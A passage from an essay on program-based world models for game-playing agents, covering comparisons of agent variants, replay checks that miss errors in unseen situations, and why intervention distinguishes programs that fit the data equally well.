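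Rodionov's results suggest that the program itself matters less. He compared four versions of an agent, all able to run code, on the same public games. With GPT-5.5, the version that described the game in text did better than one that had to maintain a program. A version that had to maintain a program and also replay the history exactly came first in every setting of the main study, sometimes narrowly. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every level in 41% fewer moves than people needed. A strong enough model evidently doesn't need a permanent program for these games, although GPT-5.6 Sol's developers trained it after the games became public.

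Rodionov also tested something close to Wentworth's preference for repeated parts. One version of the agent received regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules. It scored higher than the otherwise identical version in three of four settings, all but the one with the weaker model and less reasoning. Each version played each game only once per setting, so this is mild evidence that looking for shared rules helps. The prompts didn't measure description length, and the agent carried nothing over from one game to the next. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) likewise describes world models written as programs as reusable but specific to one environment.

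In both studies the agent can write recursive programs, but the score doesn't depend on whether it does. Each move is an intervention on the game, and Zeng and colleagues' software checks the move's predicted effect. The player's decisions again come from outside the program.

### Programs that fit equally well

As Rodionov points out, a program that passes a replay check agrees with the recorded moves but can still be wrong about situations that haven't occurred. One of the games has refuelling stations that work only once. A program in which they work repeatedly fits every history in which the player visits each station once. When Zeng and colleagues removed the check on each move, the agent made this mistake, went back to a used station and ran out of energy.

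Models with similar accuracy on new data can also differ in how useful they are for planning. PoE-World learns some constraints on possible scenes, for example that a player on a rope must be lined up with the rope's centre. In Montezuma's Revenge, its accuracy in predicting the next observation was 31% with these constraints and 30% without them, but the planner reached the key in five of nine attempts with them and only two of nine without. Nine attempts are too few to rule out chance, though the altered version of the game showed a similar difference.

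A preference for short descriptions may select the wrong program among those that fit the data. At 8 bits per gate, the prior favours the nine-gate version of Wentworth's full adder over the 11-gate one by 16 bits, or 65,536 to 1, even if the actual chip has 11 gates. If the chip never errs, observing its sums can never correct this. If each gate errs 1% of the time, watching the chip add 1 and 1 gives about 0.014 bits of evidence for the 11-gate design per addition, so reaching even odds takes about 1,100 additions. Intervening is much quicker, because if we force the first gate of the first XOR to output 1 while the chip adds 1 and 1, the 11-gate chip normally returns 3 and the nine-gate chip returns 1.

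Researchers set some of the boundaries between objects and between rules in these learned models. PoE-World receives a list of objects from a detector that the researchers corrected by hand, and its prompts show changes to only one type of object at a time, to keep the rules for different types separate. Khan and colleagues rebuilt their game so that it exposes every object and its properties. Good predictions from these models therefore aren't evidence that the learner found the objects.

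In ARC-AGI-3, the agent sees only a coloured grid and has to decide what the objects are. The replay check tests only the program's predictions of what the player will observe, so it cannot distinguish a program that treats a key and its colour as one object from one that stores them separately but makes the same predictions.

Changing one of the rules would reveal more about which predictions share a mechanism, because predictions that fail together may depend on the same one. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) includes tests in which a rule changes partway through. The learner's score depends on how soon it notices the change, not on whether it has grouped the affected predictions under one rule.
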